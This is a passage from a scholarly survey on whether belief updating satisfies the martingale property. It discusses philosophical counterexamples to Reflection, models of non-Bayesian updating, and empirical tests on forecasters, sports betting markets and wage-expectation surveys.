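The obvious reply to Spiegler is that ruling out a model is also an assumption. If an analyst allows only certain models and a person's beliefs fit none of them, the failed test does not show whether the person is not a Bayesian or the analyst's list is too short.

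Bohren and Hauser exclude models in which people expect signals that never occur, which are the models behind Molavi's theorem. Under their rules, the thousand doctors who all rose from 0.5 to 0.9 have no Bayesian explanation. But if the warning sign these doctors feared appears in one patient in a million, a model that expects it half the time is allowed, even though a thousand doctors would almost certainly never see it. Bohren and Hauser call the restriction primarily technical, since a model may be wrong about a signal's probability by any amount, as long as it doesn't treat a possible signal as impossible or an impossible one as possible. Yet the restriction decides whether the thousand doctors count as Bayesians, and their data could not show whether the sign is very rare or nonexistent.

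Noor and Yang assume that trust and the alternative stay fixed as the stated process changes. They defend this by showing that someone who varies them can accept trades that are sure to lose money. They also concede that the assumption suits only statements for which the source is equally credible. A student might reasonably believe an advisor who claims to be right 75% of the time but doubt one who claims to be right 99% of the time, and she would then fail their conditions.

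This reply shows that a restriction needs a defence, but it does not make all models equally good. The extra assumptions are useful in the case of the seller of 20-cent tickets, because they commit her to a price and so let an analyst test whether she holds the model. An updating rule alone does not commit her to a price because it leaves open what people expect to believe, and Bohren and Hauser call the approach incomplete for this reason. Evidence about someone's expectations therefore cannot count against the claim that she neglects base rates until the claim specifies whether she foresees her own neglect. Spiegler's burden should fall on both explanations, and the fair way to compare them is to specify the forecast each one implies before collecting the answers.

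Most existing records of beliefs contain no forecasts and no variation in what people heard about their evidence, so an analyst can seldom use these records to check whether people held the model that would excuse their failure of the martingale test.

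## The case that good reasoning can break the martingale property

On all the views discussed so far, a person who updates by Bayes' rule from a correct model will pass a martingale test. The views differ on what to conclude when someone fails. Some philosophers go further and argue that a person can reason well and still fail, even when her model isn't wrong. Her failure would be a false alarm if the test is meant to detect bad reasoning, but not if it is only meant to detect departures from Bayes' rule.

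### When a person should not trust her later beliefs

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells a person to treat her future self as an expert. If she learned that tomorrow she will give a claim A the probability r, she should give it r today:

P(A | tomorrow's probability of A is r) = r

Reflection implies the martingale property, because anyone who obeys it has a present belief equal to her expected later belief. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the known counterexamples to Reflection into six types. In one counterexample, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. A woman who knows she is about to take LSQ expects to have that belief later, but she would be foolish to adopt it now. In another, from William Talbott, a man eating spaghetti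 knows that he will eventually forget this dinner. He will remember only that he has spaghetti one night in ten, so he can foresee that his belief that he ate spaghetti tonight will fall from near certainty to 0.1.

Forgetting like this would show up in a movement test. Suppose an analyst asks many diners whether they had spaghetti on a certain evening, first at the table and again a year later. One in ten lowers their probability from 1 to 0.1, and the rest raise theirs from 0 to 0.1. The average belief is 0.1 both times, so a check on the mean would not detect the change. But movement averages 0.09 while uncertainty rises by 0.09, which gives an excess movement of 0.18. The analyst might attribute this to base-rate neglect or overreaction, although 0.1 is a sensible belief for someone who remembers only how often they eat spaghetti.

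A belief can change predictably even when the person's memory is intact. In Frank Arntzenius's example, monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller will reach Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. A traveller on the mountain path can see where she is, but she knows that on arrival she will give the mountains a probability of only 1/2, because she would have the same memories either way. Her belief will fall from 1 to 1/2 even though she has forgotten nothing and reasons as well as anyone could from what she has on arrival.

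Van Fraassen had defended Reflection with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to a person when she makes them but together are certain to lose her money. Before taking LSQ, the woman would sell for one cent a ticket that pays a dollar if she can fly. Once the drug takes effect, she would buy the ticket back for 99 cents, a sure loss of 98 cents. Briggs argues that this reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, because her beliefs cannot all be true, but someone who merely suspects herself of doing so may have good evidence for it. Briggs thinks the similar Dutch book against people who plan to break Bayes' rule does reveal incoherence.

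Briggs's repaired principle requires a person to obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. Few people can be certain of that, so a second principle covers everyone else:

P(A | tomorrow's probability of A is r) = r − D

Here D is the amount by which a person expects r to overshoot what her evidence will support. Suppose a woman is 90 percent sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. She also knows that he will make her certain of whatever he says. If she learned that she would end up certain of heads, she should give heads a probability of 0.95, since Persi is 90 percent likely to know and has an even chance of guessing right if he doesn't. D is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

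The example of Persi's friend also shows that Reflection requires more than the martingale property. She expects to end at 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages to her present 1/2, so a test of that step alone would detect no problem. If the analyst also includes the outcome, her belief moves from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1, in 5 percent of cases. Her total movement then averages 0.30 against a starting uncertainty of 0.25, a ratio of 1.2.

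Knowing that one makes mistakes is not enough to break Reflection. If a person thinks she is as likely to overrate her evidence as to underrate it, and by the same amount, her D is about zero. Reflection also still applies to a scientist who expects to lose confidence in a discovery for good reasons, as most scientists in a similar position do. Briggs holds that the scientist should lower her confidence now if the evidence she expects is true and not misleading.

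Van Fraassen (1995) compares most of the critics' examples to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would disturb his mind, and Spohn (2023) considers it well known by now that Reflection holds only under restrictions. The martingale test still works as a test of Bayes' rule in these cases. The drug user, the diner and the traveller do not get from their earlier beliefs to their later ones by Bayes' rule, and the test can detect this. It can't show which belief is at fault, or whether either is. The drug user's belief before taking LSQ is fine, and the diner and the traveller reason well both times.

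### Predicting which side one will join

Briggs's own counterexample concerns a student who is unsure whether God exists and is considering a university where the professors believe that people may choose their beliefs. She is 90 percent sure that studying there would make her a believer. This expected change of mind should influence her current belief if she thinks the university would teach her to notice real evidence that she now misses, but she can ignore it if she thinks the university would only corrupt her standards.

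In the blog post *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that most people entering politics are in a similar position. Standard Bayesian models can explain how people with different evidence come to disagree, but he thinks they cannot explain why people can predict how their own views will change. He cites a study in which 30.3 percent of students became more liberal at college and 16.8 percent became more conservative. A moderate about to enrol therefore seems to have reason to expect a shift to the left. But a forecast about a single belief is hard to prove, so Dorst bases his main argument on two beliefs.

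Nathan has no political opinions yet. He gives a probability of 1/2 to the claim that abortion is wrong and 1/2 to the claim that guns increase safety, and he sees no connection between them. He therefore gives a probability of 1/2 to the claims being both true or both false. But he knows that nearly everyone who follows politics ends up accepting both claims or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks he has at least a 40 percent chance of becoming a Republican who is at least 70 percent sure that both are true, and at least a 40 percent chance of becoming a Democrat who is at least 70 percent sure that both are false. His expected later probability that the claims are both true or both false is then at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, though his present probability is 0.5.

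Nathan could avoid this by giving up the assumption that the claims are unrelated. He might reason that if Republicans are right about abortion, they are more likely to be right about guns too. Dorst's more general argument is meant to cover this case. It uses the *covariance* of two claims, which is the probability that both are true minus the product of their separate probabilities. The covariance is zero if Nathan treats the claims as unrelated and positive if he thinks they tend to go together. For anyone who satisfies the martingale property,

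covariance now = expected covariance later + covariance between the two later beliefs

The equation follows because the later probability that both claims are true equals the product of the two later beliefs plus the later covariance. Averaging both sides and subtracting the product of the present beliefs gives the equation. Dorst assumes that Nathan expects his later beliefs about abortion and guns to rise or fall together, and does not expect his covariance to fall. The equation's right side is then larger than its left, so the martingale property fails for the combined claim even if it holds for each claim separately.

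Dorst calls the first assumption "No Expected Conspiracy" and considers it obvious, because otherwise Nathan would have to expect to see the claims as more opposed than he does now. But a Bayesian's covariance between two claims can fall without her coming to see them as more opposed. If she thinks the claims tend to go together and then learns for certain whether each is true, her covariance drops to zero because she is no longer uncertain about either.

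Suppose a Bayesian Nathan expects to end up with a probability of either 0.9 on both claims or 0.1 on both, with equal chances, and to treat the claims as independent from then on. Either way, he will give a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 that the claims are both true or both false, so he must already give that probability today. He must also think that if abortion is wrong, there is an 82 percent chance that guns increase safety. These beliefs are consistent, but few people without political opinions would express them. Dorst's argument therefore probably applies to many real people, though its first assumption isn't as safe as he suggests.

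If Nathan rejects the 82 percent, he must think that his later beliefs will depend on something other than good evidence about abortion and guns, such as the company he keeps. Briggs's principle then does not require him to match his present beliefs to his later ones. His present beliefs are sound, but his later ones will not come from Bayes' rule and a correct model, so failing the martingale test would be an accurate result.

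The movement test would not detect Nathan's violation, however. His beliefs about abortion and guns each average 1/2 before and after. His belief that the two claims are both true or both false rises from 0.5 to 0.82 whichever side he joins, but excess movement is always zero for a change that starts at 1/2. The plain average change would show the rise if the analyst had asked about the combination. Dorst warns that people take a phrase like "if and only if" to suggest a real connection between the claims, so it would be safer to ask for the probability of each of the four combinations.

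### Evidence that is hard to read

Dorst thinks Nathan can be rational. In *Rational Polarization* (Dorst, 2023), he explains the case by *ambiguous* evidence, which leaves a person reasonably unsure what she ought to believe. He defines a rational update as one that respects the value of evidence, meaning that whatever choice she may face, she expects to do at least as well by acting on her updated belief as on her present one. He proves that, under this definition, predictable polarization can be rational if and only if evidence is ambiguous.

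A word puzzle shows how this is supposed to work. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows Haley a string of letters with gaps. If the coin landed heads, the string can be completed to make an English word, as P_A_ET can be ("planet"). If it landed tails, it cannot, as with P_G_ER. She has seven seconds, and she finds the word half the time when there is one. If she finds it, she knows that the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, she may still half-notice that the string looks like a word, without being able to tell whether she has noticed anything. On Dorst's account, she should then be more confident if there is a word than if there is none:

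| Case | Probability | Belief in heads if she uses only whether she found a word | Belief in heads on the ambiguity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The beliefs in the last column are always closer to the truth than 1/2 is, so in any fixed choice Haley would do at least as well by acting on them as on her prior. Yet their average is above 1/2, and she can work this out before she sees the string. Her belief in heads should rise on average because a word is easier to recognize than the absence of one.

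A standard Bayesian will ask whether Haley gets a feeling that the string looks like a word. If she does, the feeling is a signal, even if it is faint and unreliable. She can assign one probability to having it when there is a word and another to having it when there is none, and her beliefs will then average 1/2. If she gets no such feeling, she has no basis for a credence of 2/3 in one case and 1/3 in the other. On this view, her prior should include her uncertainty about how to read the evidence, and there is then no need to appeal to ambiguity.

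In the column, Haley's rational belief is 1/3 only when there is no word. If she knew that it was 1/3, she could conclude that the coin landed tails, so the account requires her not to know her own rational belief. Dorst accepts this, since such uncertainty is what he means by ambiguity. But an analyst works with beliefs that people write down. If Haley always wrote the rational figure, she could read her own answer and solve the puzzle. Her written answers must therefore sometimes differ from the rational ones, and the theorem does not establish what the written answers will average.

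Betting gives a similar result. Suppose that before the search, a bookmaker gives Haley 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. After the search, he buys a ticket from her that pays a dollar on tails, at the price that matches her belief. He is sure to collect a dollar, and on the figures in the last column the two tickets cost him about 92 cents on average. Haley can foresee this loss, which seems a strong reason to reject the account. A defender can answer that the bookmaker has to know her rational belief to quote that price, and anyone who knew it would also know whether there was a word. The value of evidence protects her when the terms of a bet are fixed in advance, but not when someone sets them using knowledge of her belief.

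The central dispute is whether a person can be obliged to respond to a clue she cannot identify. If she can, a failed martingale test may be compatible with good reasoning, although it still rules out Bayesian updating in the ordinary sense, where a person knows what she has learned. If she cannot, Haley should go to 1/3 whenever she finds no word, and a predictable rise is a mistake. Dorst acknowledged in a 2019 essay for Phenomenal World that he could not establish that people's actual habits of interpreting evidence are rational, only that they could be.

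### Possibilities nobody had considered

Both sides of that dispute assume that Haley knows everything that might happen. A person may also learn something she had never thought of, so her prior gave it no probability at all, not even zero. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) describes a patient who knows that he has one of three diseases, A, B or C. He gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. His doctor then tells him that C is actually two diseases, C1 and C2, and that his test results rule out C2.

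Bayes' rule requires a prior probability for the evidence, and the patient has none because he had never heard of C2. Piermont's solution, *extended Bayesianism*, treats him as if he updated in two steps. He first divides the 1/4 for C between C1 and C2 in any way he likes, leaving A and B unchanged, and then applies Bayes' rule. If he splits C equally, ruling out C2 removes 1/8, and his new probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A different split would give different numbers, but A must end between 1/2 and 2/3, and it must stay twice as likely as B because the news does not favour one over the other.

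The patient cannot use the martingale property as a guide here. He could not have worked out an expected posterior before the call, because his list of possible news left out the news he got. Once he has divided C, he can say how likely that news was and check that his expected posterior would have equalled his prior, but by then he already knows what the doctor told him.

The patient has much more freedom if the news is unconnected to anything he had considered. Suppose the doctor instead tells him that he carries a gene he has never heard of, and that each of the three diseases can occur with or without it. He may decide that 90 percent of patients with A carry the gene and 10 percent of those with B or C. This raises his probability of A from 1/2 to 0.9, and other rates could move it almost anywhere. Piermont shows that extended Bayesianism then requires only that anything with a probability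 of zero stays at zero. Molavi's theorem leaves the same requirement when there are finitely many states, but it applies to Bayesians who had a mistaken view about their signals, whereas the patient had no view about the gene.

If beliefs drift because people keep learning of possibilities like these, the test correctly rejects the hypothesis that they had a complete and correct model from the start. But an analyst would be wrong to take the failure as evidence of poor reasoning, because the patient followed Bayes' rule as far as it applied. The analyst can still catch some mistakes, but only if they know what people learned. For example, if the patient hears that C2 is out and moves to 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, he has made A three times as likely as B for no reason.

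Piermont's patient follows Bayes' rule once he has enlarged his list, but other updating rules depart from it at every step and still share some of its merits.

### Rules that keep part of what Bayes' rule offers

In the symmetric drug trial, a recovery followed by a failure should return the doctor to her original belief, since the two results cancel. It should also make no difference whether she updates after each patient or once after both. In *Divisible Updating*, Cripps (2019) studies rules with this second property, which he calls divisibility. He adds three milder requirements: uninformative signals change nothing, the names of signals don't matter, and the right evidence could lead to any belief. He proves that under every rule meeting all four requirements, a person converts her belief into a "shadow" belief, updates the shadow by Bayes' rule, and converts the result back.

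Overreaction is a simple example. Suppose the doctor starts at 1/2 and squares the likelihood ratio of every result, which corresponds to β = 2 in Augenblick and Rabin's model of biases. Her belief rises to 0.9 after one recovery, where a Bayesian's would rise to 0.75. After a second patient, it rises to 0.988 if that patient recovers and returns to 0.5 if not. Given one recovery, the true chance of another is 5/8, so her expected next belief is about 0.80, well below her current 0.9. Her ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction over the two patients is about 1.5, so she clearly fails the test.

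Her shadow belief, found by taking the square root of her odds, goes from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.9 or 0.5. This is the stream of a Bayesian with a correct model, and it has the martingale property. The conversion is less helpful if she starts elsewhere. If her actual belief starts at 1/5, her shadow belief starts at 1/3, so it is the belief of a Bayesian with a different prior. The shadow belief has the martingale property under that prior, but it can still drift under the true process.

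If the doctor acts on 0.9 after a single recovery, she is not Bayesian, and the test correctly shows this. But the shadow belief might be what she really thinks, with 0.9 only her way of expressing it on a scale from 0 to 1. In that case her reasoning is sound, and the test gives the wrong result because it treats her reports as her beliefs. Her reports alone cannot show which is true, though her bets might. Even if she does believe 0.9, Cripps shows that she will eventually find the truth if her model contains it and some mild conditions hold, including continuity.

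The reverse case is the bias described by Bohren and Hauser in which a person moves only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. This keeps the martingale property under the person's own beliefs but loses divisibility. A doctor who always moves halfway goes from 0.5 to 0.625 after a recovery and then to about 0.491 after a failure, but she would end at about 0.509 if the failure came first. Cripps proves that any rule under which the expected posterior equals the prior produces the beliefs of a Bayesian with wrong signal probabilities. With more than two states, a rule that is also divisible and meets his other requirements must be Bayes' rule.

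Moving only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior can work better than Bayes' rule when the model is wrong, even though it looks like a failure to use the evidence. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show this in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* for a learner who moves a smaller fraction of the way as evidence accumulates, for example 1/n after the nth observation.

Suppose the doctor thinks that patients on a new drug recover either 3/4 of the time or 1/4 of the time, but the real rate is 2/3. If she updates by Bayes' rule, she will become certain of 3/4, the closer of the two, and will always expect too many recoveries. If she uses the cautious rule, her belief in the higher rate will settle at 5/6. She then expects recoveries with probability 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3, which is the real rate, although she never considered it. Bervoets and colleagues prove that the cautious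 learner's predictions always converge to the best mixture of the possibilities she considers, while a Bayesian's converge to the best single one. In another example, a person wrongly assumes that diet and sleep are unrelated causes of health. The cautious rule lets her predict the link between them correctly, because mixing several patterns that each lack the link can produce a pattern that has it.

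Better predictions don't always come with more accurate beliefs about the state. In another example, a signal occurs two thirds of the time in the true state, but the learner thinks it occurs 10 percent of the time in that state and 90 percent of the time in the other. Bayes' rule leads her to certainty in the wrong state, while the cautious rule leaves her with a probability of 7/24 on the true one. If she instead thinks the signal occurs 90 percent of the time in the true state and 10 percent in the other, Bayes' rule leads her to certainty in the true state, and the cautious rule stops at 17/24.

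The benefit comes from this particular kind of caution. Bervoets and colleagues also examine a rule that raises the likelihood ratio to a power below 1, which is how Augenblick and Rabin model underreaction. In the long run, this rule leads to the same certainty as Bayes' rule. Overreaction can make beliefs swing without ever settling.

A Bayesian can object that the doctor should have used a better model. If she had allowed for every recovery rate between 1/4 and 3/4, Bayes' rule would also have led her to 2/3. Bervoets and colleagues acknowledge that their learner ends up predicting only as well as a Bayesian who considers all the mixtures, but their rule is useful to someone who can't list or compute with all the mixtures. The doctor can also use it to detect a wrong model, because her model must be wrong if no two possibilities predict the same thing and her beliefs never settle on one.

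The cautious doctor isn't Bayesian in her original model. A failed test would correctly show that, but it would be wrong to infer that Bayes' rule would have served her better. She may also pass the test. Once her belief has reached 5/6, the Bayesian posterior would be 15/16 after a recovery and 5/8 after a failure. Two thirds of patients recover, so these posteriors average 5/6, and her belief has no drift if she moves any fixed fraction of the way towards them. An analyst who began recording her beliefs at that point would find no failure of the martingale property, although her model is wrong and she does not follow Bayes' rule.

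## What forecasters, prediction markets and job seekers show

Records of people's beliefs seldom include the evidence they saw or what they thought it meant. When such a record fails the movement test by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the reports, the priors, the model of the evidence or the updating. The failure alone does not show which, but other features of the data can sometimes narrow it down.

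Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on volunteer forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting exchange. Brown and Chan (2025) ran it on Americans' wage expectations in *How Much Can I Make?*. The last column of the table shows how large a typical reporting error would have to be for reporting error alone to explain each result, given that noise adds twice its variance to every recorded change.

| Data | Size | Movement / uncertainty reduction | Error that would explain it |
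|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of world events, 2011–2014 | 3,408 people, 291 events | 1.20 | 8 percentage points |
| Fangraphs baseball algorithm, 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 | None, since noise raises the ratio |
| Betfair sports prices, 2006–2014 | 286,257 events | 1.05 | 1.3 points |
| US wage expectations, 2015–2019 | 2,456 people | 5.18 | 25 points in each of six pay ranges |

### Forecasters who revise too much

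Barbara Mellers and colleagues recruited the forecasters through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. Forecasters chose their own questions, could revise at any time, and earned money for taking part but not for accuracy. They averaged 119 forecasts on 55 events, so a typical stream has about two forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome at the end of the stream.

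Excess movement averaged 0.0137 per change, more than four standard errors above zero, while uncertainty reduction averaged 0.0683. Excess movement was positive for 64 percent of forecasters. It was also fairly stable for individual forecasters, with a correlation of 0.23 between the first and second halves of a year, and 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average.

Reporting noise would have to be very large to explain the extra movement. People near 0 or 100 percent have little room for error, so Augenblick and Rabin calculate that at a true belief of 1/2, the standard deviation of the noise would have to be 13 points. One report in twenty would then miss the true belief by more than 25 points. By the same calculation, errors that stay within 10 points 95 percent of the time would explain only about 3 of the 20 percentage points of extra movement. Rounding to the nearest 10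 percent would explain about 2 more, if it acts like a random error of up to 5 points.

Noise also doesn't fit the pattern of excess movement. The forecasters' last reports were closer to certainty than their first, which leaves less room for error. Yet Augenblick and Rabin's figures imply that excess movement was larger between the last report and the outcome, at about 0.018, than between reports, at about 0.010. The positive figure for the last step means that the final reports were too extreme. But stable individual differences don't help rule out noise, because some people are consistently careless.

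Forecasters chose when to report, which can distort the changes between reports. Suppose the doctor whose first patient recovered is at 3/4 and reports again only if the second patient does not recover. Every recorded revision would then go from 3/4 to 1/2. Adding the outcomes corrects this, because the streams in which she stays silent go straight from 3/4 to the truth, and the drug works in 90 percent of them. Excess movement is +0.125 in the 3/8 of cases where she reports and averages −0.075 in the other 5/8, so the overall average is zero. The forecasters' ratio was 1.32 without the outcomes, and selective reporting may have contributed to it. Selective reporting can't explain the ratio of 1.20 with the outcomes included, because forecasters could decide whether to report based only on what they knew at the time.

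A more serious concern is that thousands of people forecast the same few events. An event that everyone gives a 10 percent chance adds 0.72 to each person's excess movement if it happens and subtracts 0.08 if it doesn't. These average zero over many events, but a single surprise affects everyone who forecast that event. Augenblick and Rabin's standard errors allow for correlation among people who forecast the same event and among one person's forecasts. They do not fully allow for news that affects several events at once, such as a war. If shared news is the main source of sampling error, the result would lose significance at the 5 percent level only if the 291 events overlapped so much that they carried no more information than 60 or 70 independent ones.

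Wrong priors are much harder to exclude. The average stream began with an uncertainty of about 0.148, equivalent to a belief of 18 or 82 percent, and had a total excess movement of about 0.030. A forecaster who goes straight from 18 percent to the truth will average that much excess movement if such events happen 23 percent of the time. The exact figure depends on how the evidence arrives, but moderate overconfidence in people's first reports could explain the excess, even if they updated correctly on all later news.

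Forecasters with a misspecified model, who believed that news was somewhat more reliable than it is, could also produce a ratio of 1.2. Without belief forecasts, we can't distinguish them from forecasters who knew how reliable the news was but exaggerated it. The result is good evidence that the forecasters were not Bayesians with correct priors and models, but it doesn't show that they broke Bayes' rule.

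### An algorithm that revises too little

Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website, estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, using the inning, the number of outs and similar facts. Its algorithm apparently looks up how often teams in the same position won over roughly the previous ten years. In one 2008 game, a game-tying home run raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8 to 59.6 percent.

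Movement averaged about 0.232 per game and uncertainty reduction about 0.249. The difference is small but more than nine standard errors from zero. Random error can't explain a shortfall in movement. Selective timing can't explain it either, because the algorithm updates after every play.

Augenblick and Rabin offer three possible reasons why a sensible algorithm might fail the test. First, baseball may have changed. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90 percent of the time and now always win, the algorithm will estimate 90 percent and then rise to 100. Second, if the algorithm defines positions very narrowly, it will have few past games for each one, and its estimates will be noisy. Third, if it defines them too broadly, it may use a fact and later ignore it. For example, a team might always win after leading 2–0, while teams leading 2–1 win only 75 percent of the time overall. An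 algorithm that uses only the current score would then drop from 100 to 75 percent when the other team scores, although the first team is still certain to win.

Their examples of the second and third problems produce too much movement, so only the first problem fits the result. An analyst who saw only the probabilities might diagnose underreaction, with a β of about 0.93. But the algorithm may be using its table correctly, and the table may describe baseball as it was played in the past.

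### Wage expectations that do not settle

The New York Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks a representative sample of Americans about the best job offer they expect in the next four months. It repeats the question every four months, up to three times per person. Respondents then assign probabilities totaling 100 percent to six pay ranges based on their answer. Someone who expects $65,000 sees ranges with boundaries at $52,000, $58,500, $65,000, $71,500 and $78,000. Since the ranges change with the answer, Brown and Chan fitted a smooth curve to each later response and used it to estimate probabilities for the earlier ranges. Most people in their sample had jobs, and only about a quarter had recently looked for another.

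Summed over the six ranges, movement averaged 0.94 and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.18, a ratio of 5.18. Brown and Chan checked whether the number of ranges had inflated the ratio by merging them into two, above and below each person's first stated expectation. The ratio rose slightly, to 5.66.

The version with two ranges can be used to calculate how wrong the priors would have to be. A belief that starts at 1/2 contributes no excess movement, so the excess must come from people who were fairly sure at first which range the best offer would fall in. To produce the observed excess if everyone had started at 90 percent, their average belief at the next survey would have to be about 59 percent. A wrong prior alone could produce this only if events they considered 90 percent likely happened no more than 59 percent of the time. Brown and Chan accept that wrong priors could make Bayesians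 fail the test, and people who seldom look for work may well be this overconfident about their offers.

To test for noise, Brown and Chan simulated 10,000 surveys of Bayesians who misreport their first beliefs. The simulations matched the data only when each person's reported probabilities for the six ranges differed from their actual beliefs by a total of 116 percentage points, out of a possible 200. For example, someone could report 12 percent for a range instead of 70 and spread the missing 58 points over the other ranges. Brown and Chan conclude that noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

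This conclusion is weaker than it looks because the ranges are narrow. Someone who is sure the figure falls in one range but reports the next one has misplaced all 200 points. In the example above, an error of only $6,500 is enough to do this. Brown and Chan also find that the average error can be smaller if some people make larger errors than others.

Other results raise doubts about whether the answers record learning at all. The ratio was similar for people who had received an offer (5.3) and those who hadn't (5.1), and for people who had searched for a job (5.0) and those who hadn't (5.4). Among people who answered three times, movement was about the same from the second answer to the third as from the first to the second. Brown and Chan take this as a sign of base-rate neglect or asymmetric updating, which can stop beliefs from settling. But people who make up a new answer to a hypothetical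 question each time would produce the same pattern.

Each round of the survey also covers a new four-month period, so no two rounds concern the same event. The test is still valid if a person's possible offers come from a fixed distribution that she is gradually learning about. Brown and Chan found no statistically significant changes in the offers people reported. Among 282 people with offers in more than one survey, the average offer rose by $1,329, with a standard error of $1,622. But the average can stay the same while some people's prospects improve and others' get worse. Those people should revise their beliefs, and they need not become more certain.

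Many respondents also gave a pay range no chance at first and a substantial chance later. This happened in about 37 percent of cases if "substantial" means at least 10 percent, and in about 22 percent if it means at least 50 percent. If the zeros were literal and people's prospects stayed the same, these answers would be inconsistent with Bayes' rule under almost any model. Brown and Chan read zero as "unlikely". But even if it meant half a percent, a Bayesian could expect at most a 1 percent chance of later raising that range's probability to 50 percent. With three such ranges, the chance of this happening for any of them is at most 3 percent. So these people had very wrong priors or models, updated incorrectly, answered carelessly, or saw their prospects change.

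Conlon, Pilossoph, Wiswall and Zafar had earlier analyzed the same survey using an explicit Bayesian benchmark. According to Brown and Chan, they found that expectations rose by 47 cents for each extra dollar in an offer, compared with 16 cents under the benchmark. The benchmark treats offers as the only news people receive, so someone who also hears about a colleague's raise may wrongly appear to overreact.

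Brown and Chan find an asymmetry too. In 605 responses from people with offers, expectations moved further, relative to the size of the surprise, when offers exceeded expectations than when they fell short. They suggest that people want to be optimistic about their prospects. A general rise in wages would have a similar effect, because it would add to upward revisions and reduce downward ones. Their estimate of the change in offers is too imprecise to rule this out. Asymmetry by itself also doesn't violate Bayes' rule, since a Bayesian can respond more strongly to good news if she expects it less often.

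### Prices in sports and politics

Betfair is a British exchange where people bet against one another, and its odds imply a probability for each outcome. Augenblick and Rabin used bets placed during soccer, American football, baseball, basketball and hockey games on which side would win. They kept only the first trade in each minute to reduce the noise from rapid trading.

The ratio was 1.046. It fell to 1.012 without trades smaller than 1 percent of the average size, and to 1.004 without those smaller than 10 percent. Noise is a convincing explanation here because an error of only 1.3 points would produce the excess, and most of it disappears when the smallest trades are dropped. American football is an exception, with a ratio of 1.07 even after the strictest cut.

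An overall ratio near 1 can also hide errors that cancel. Augenblick and colleagues studied more than 20,000 sporting events from a large prediction market and sorted price changes by the time left in the game. Movement was greater than uncertainty reduction early in games and smaller near the end. Noise could cause the early excess but not the late shortfall. The pattern fits their experimental finding that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, since early plays usually reveal less about the winner than late ones. The same pattern would appear if bettors applied Bayes' rule but overestimated how much an early goal matters and underestimated how much a late one does.

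In *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026), Angelini and De Angelis measured the evidence directly, using 1,438 professional basketball games traded on Kalshi, an American exchange, from April 2025 to May 2026. They estimated each team's chance of winning, minute by minute, from the price before the game and the state of play. When this estimate rose by 10 points, the price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute. The shortfall predicted further price changes over the next several minutes, which violates the martingale property.

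Wrong priors are an unlikely cause, because prices just before the games closely matched how often teams won. Errors in the benchmark are a more serious possibility, and they would make prices seem less responsive than they are. Small mismatches between the times of plays and quotes would have the same effect. Noise in the price can also create false predictability, because a price that is briefly too low and then recovers looks like one that responded incompletely at first.

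The Betfair data give a rough check. Suppose prices covered 64 percent of every justified change in the first minute and the rest soon after. Movement would then be too low, because splitting a change into steps reduces the sum of squares. If the rest came in the second minute, movement would be 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54, of what it should be. If it came more gradually, the figure would be between 0.41 and 0.54. Betfair's ratio for basketball was 0.99. Kalshi's prices may adjust more slowly than Betfair's, but the comparison suggests that noise or an imperfect benchmark accounts for some of the first-minute shortfall.

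Angelini and De Angelis also find that prices responded less fully to striking events, such as a change of lead, when few people were trading. In such a market, a quoted price may be out of date even if everyone watching has updated their beliefs correctly. Traders could not easily profit from the delay because the gap between buying and selling prices was too wide, so the delay could persist without any mistaken reasoning.

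Political markets seem to err in a different way. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and on another exchange, Polymarket, are often too close to 50 percent. If events priced at 70 percent happen 80 percent of the time, for example, prices must rise by 10 points on average by the time the outcome is known. Such a bias would produce too little movement. The two exchanges are not fully independent samples, because the same election can decide contracts on both.

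### Why a market can pass when its traders would fail

A market price can be a martingale even when no trader's beliefs are. Suppose two traders start at 1/2 and see a signal that should take them to 0.75. One overreacts and goes to 0.9, while the other underreacts and goes to 0.6. If the price is the average of their beliefs, it moves to exactly 0.75, even though both traders updated incorrectly.

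Averaging also reduces errors that are independent across people. If the forecasters' extra movement came entirely from independent errors, averaging the beliefs of 100 forecasters would cut the noise variance to a hundredth. The ratio would then fall from 1.20 to about 1.002, if uncertainty fell by the same amount. Augenblick and Rabin tentatively suggest from their results that markets dampen individual errors in this way, but their forecasters and bettors were different people predicting different things.

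A prediction market's price need not reflect the average trader's beliefs. A few well-informed people with enough money can correct it whenever it drifts, while everyone else goes on updating badly and losing money to them. An analyst would need a record of each trader's beliefs to find out whether the others are Bayesian.

If most people overreact to the same early goal, averaging their beliefs won't cancel their errors. The price will also move too far unless someone bets enough against them, and a few skilled traders won't always do so.

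## Whether experiments can separate a wrong model from wrong updating

An experimenter can say exactly how far a piece of evidence should move a belief because he creates the evidence himself, whereas an outsider can rarely say how far a goal should have moved a betting price. In the standard design, which psychologists introduced in the 1960s, the experimenter fills one urn mostly with red balls and another mostly with blue ones. He picks an urn at random, shows the subject a ball from it, and asks her for the probability that it is the mostly red urn. If three-quarters of the balls in each urn are its main colour, a red ball should raise that probability from 1/2 to 3/4.

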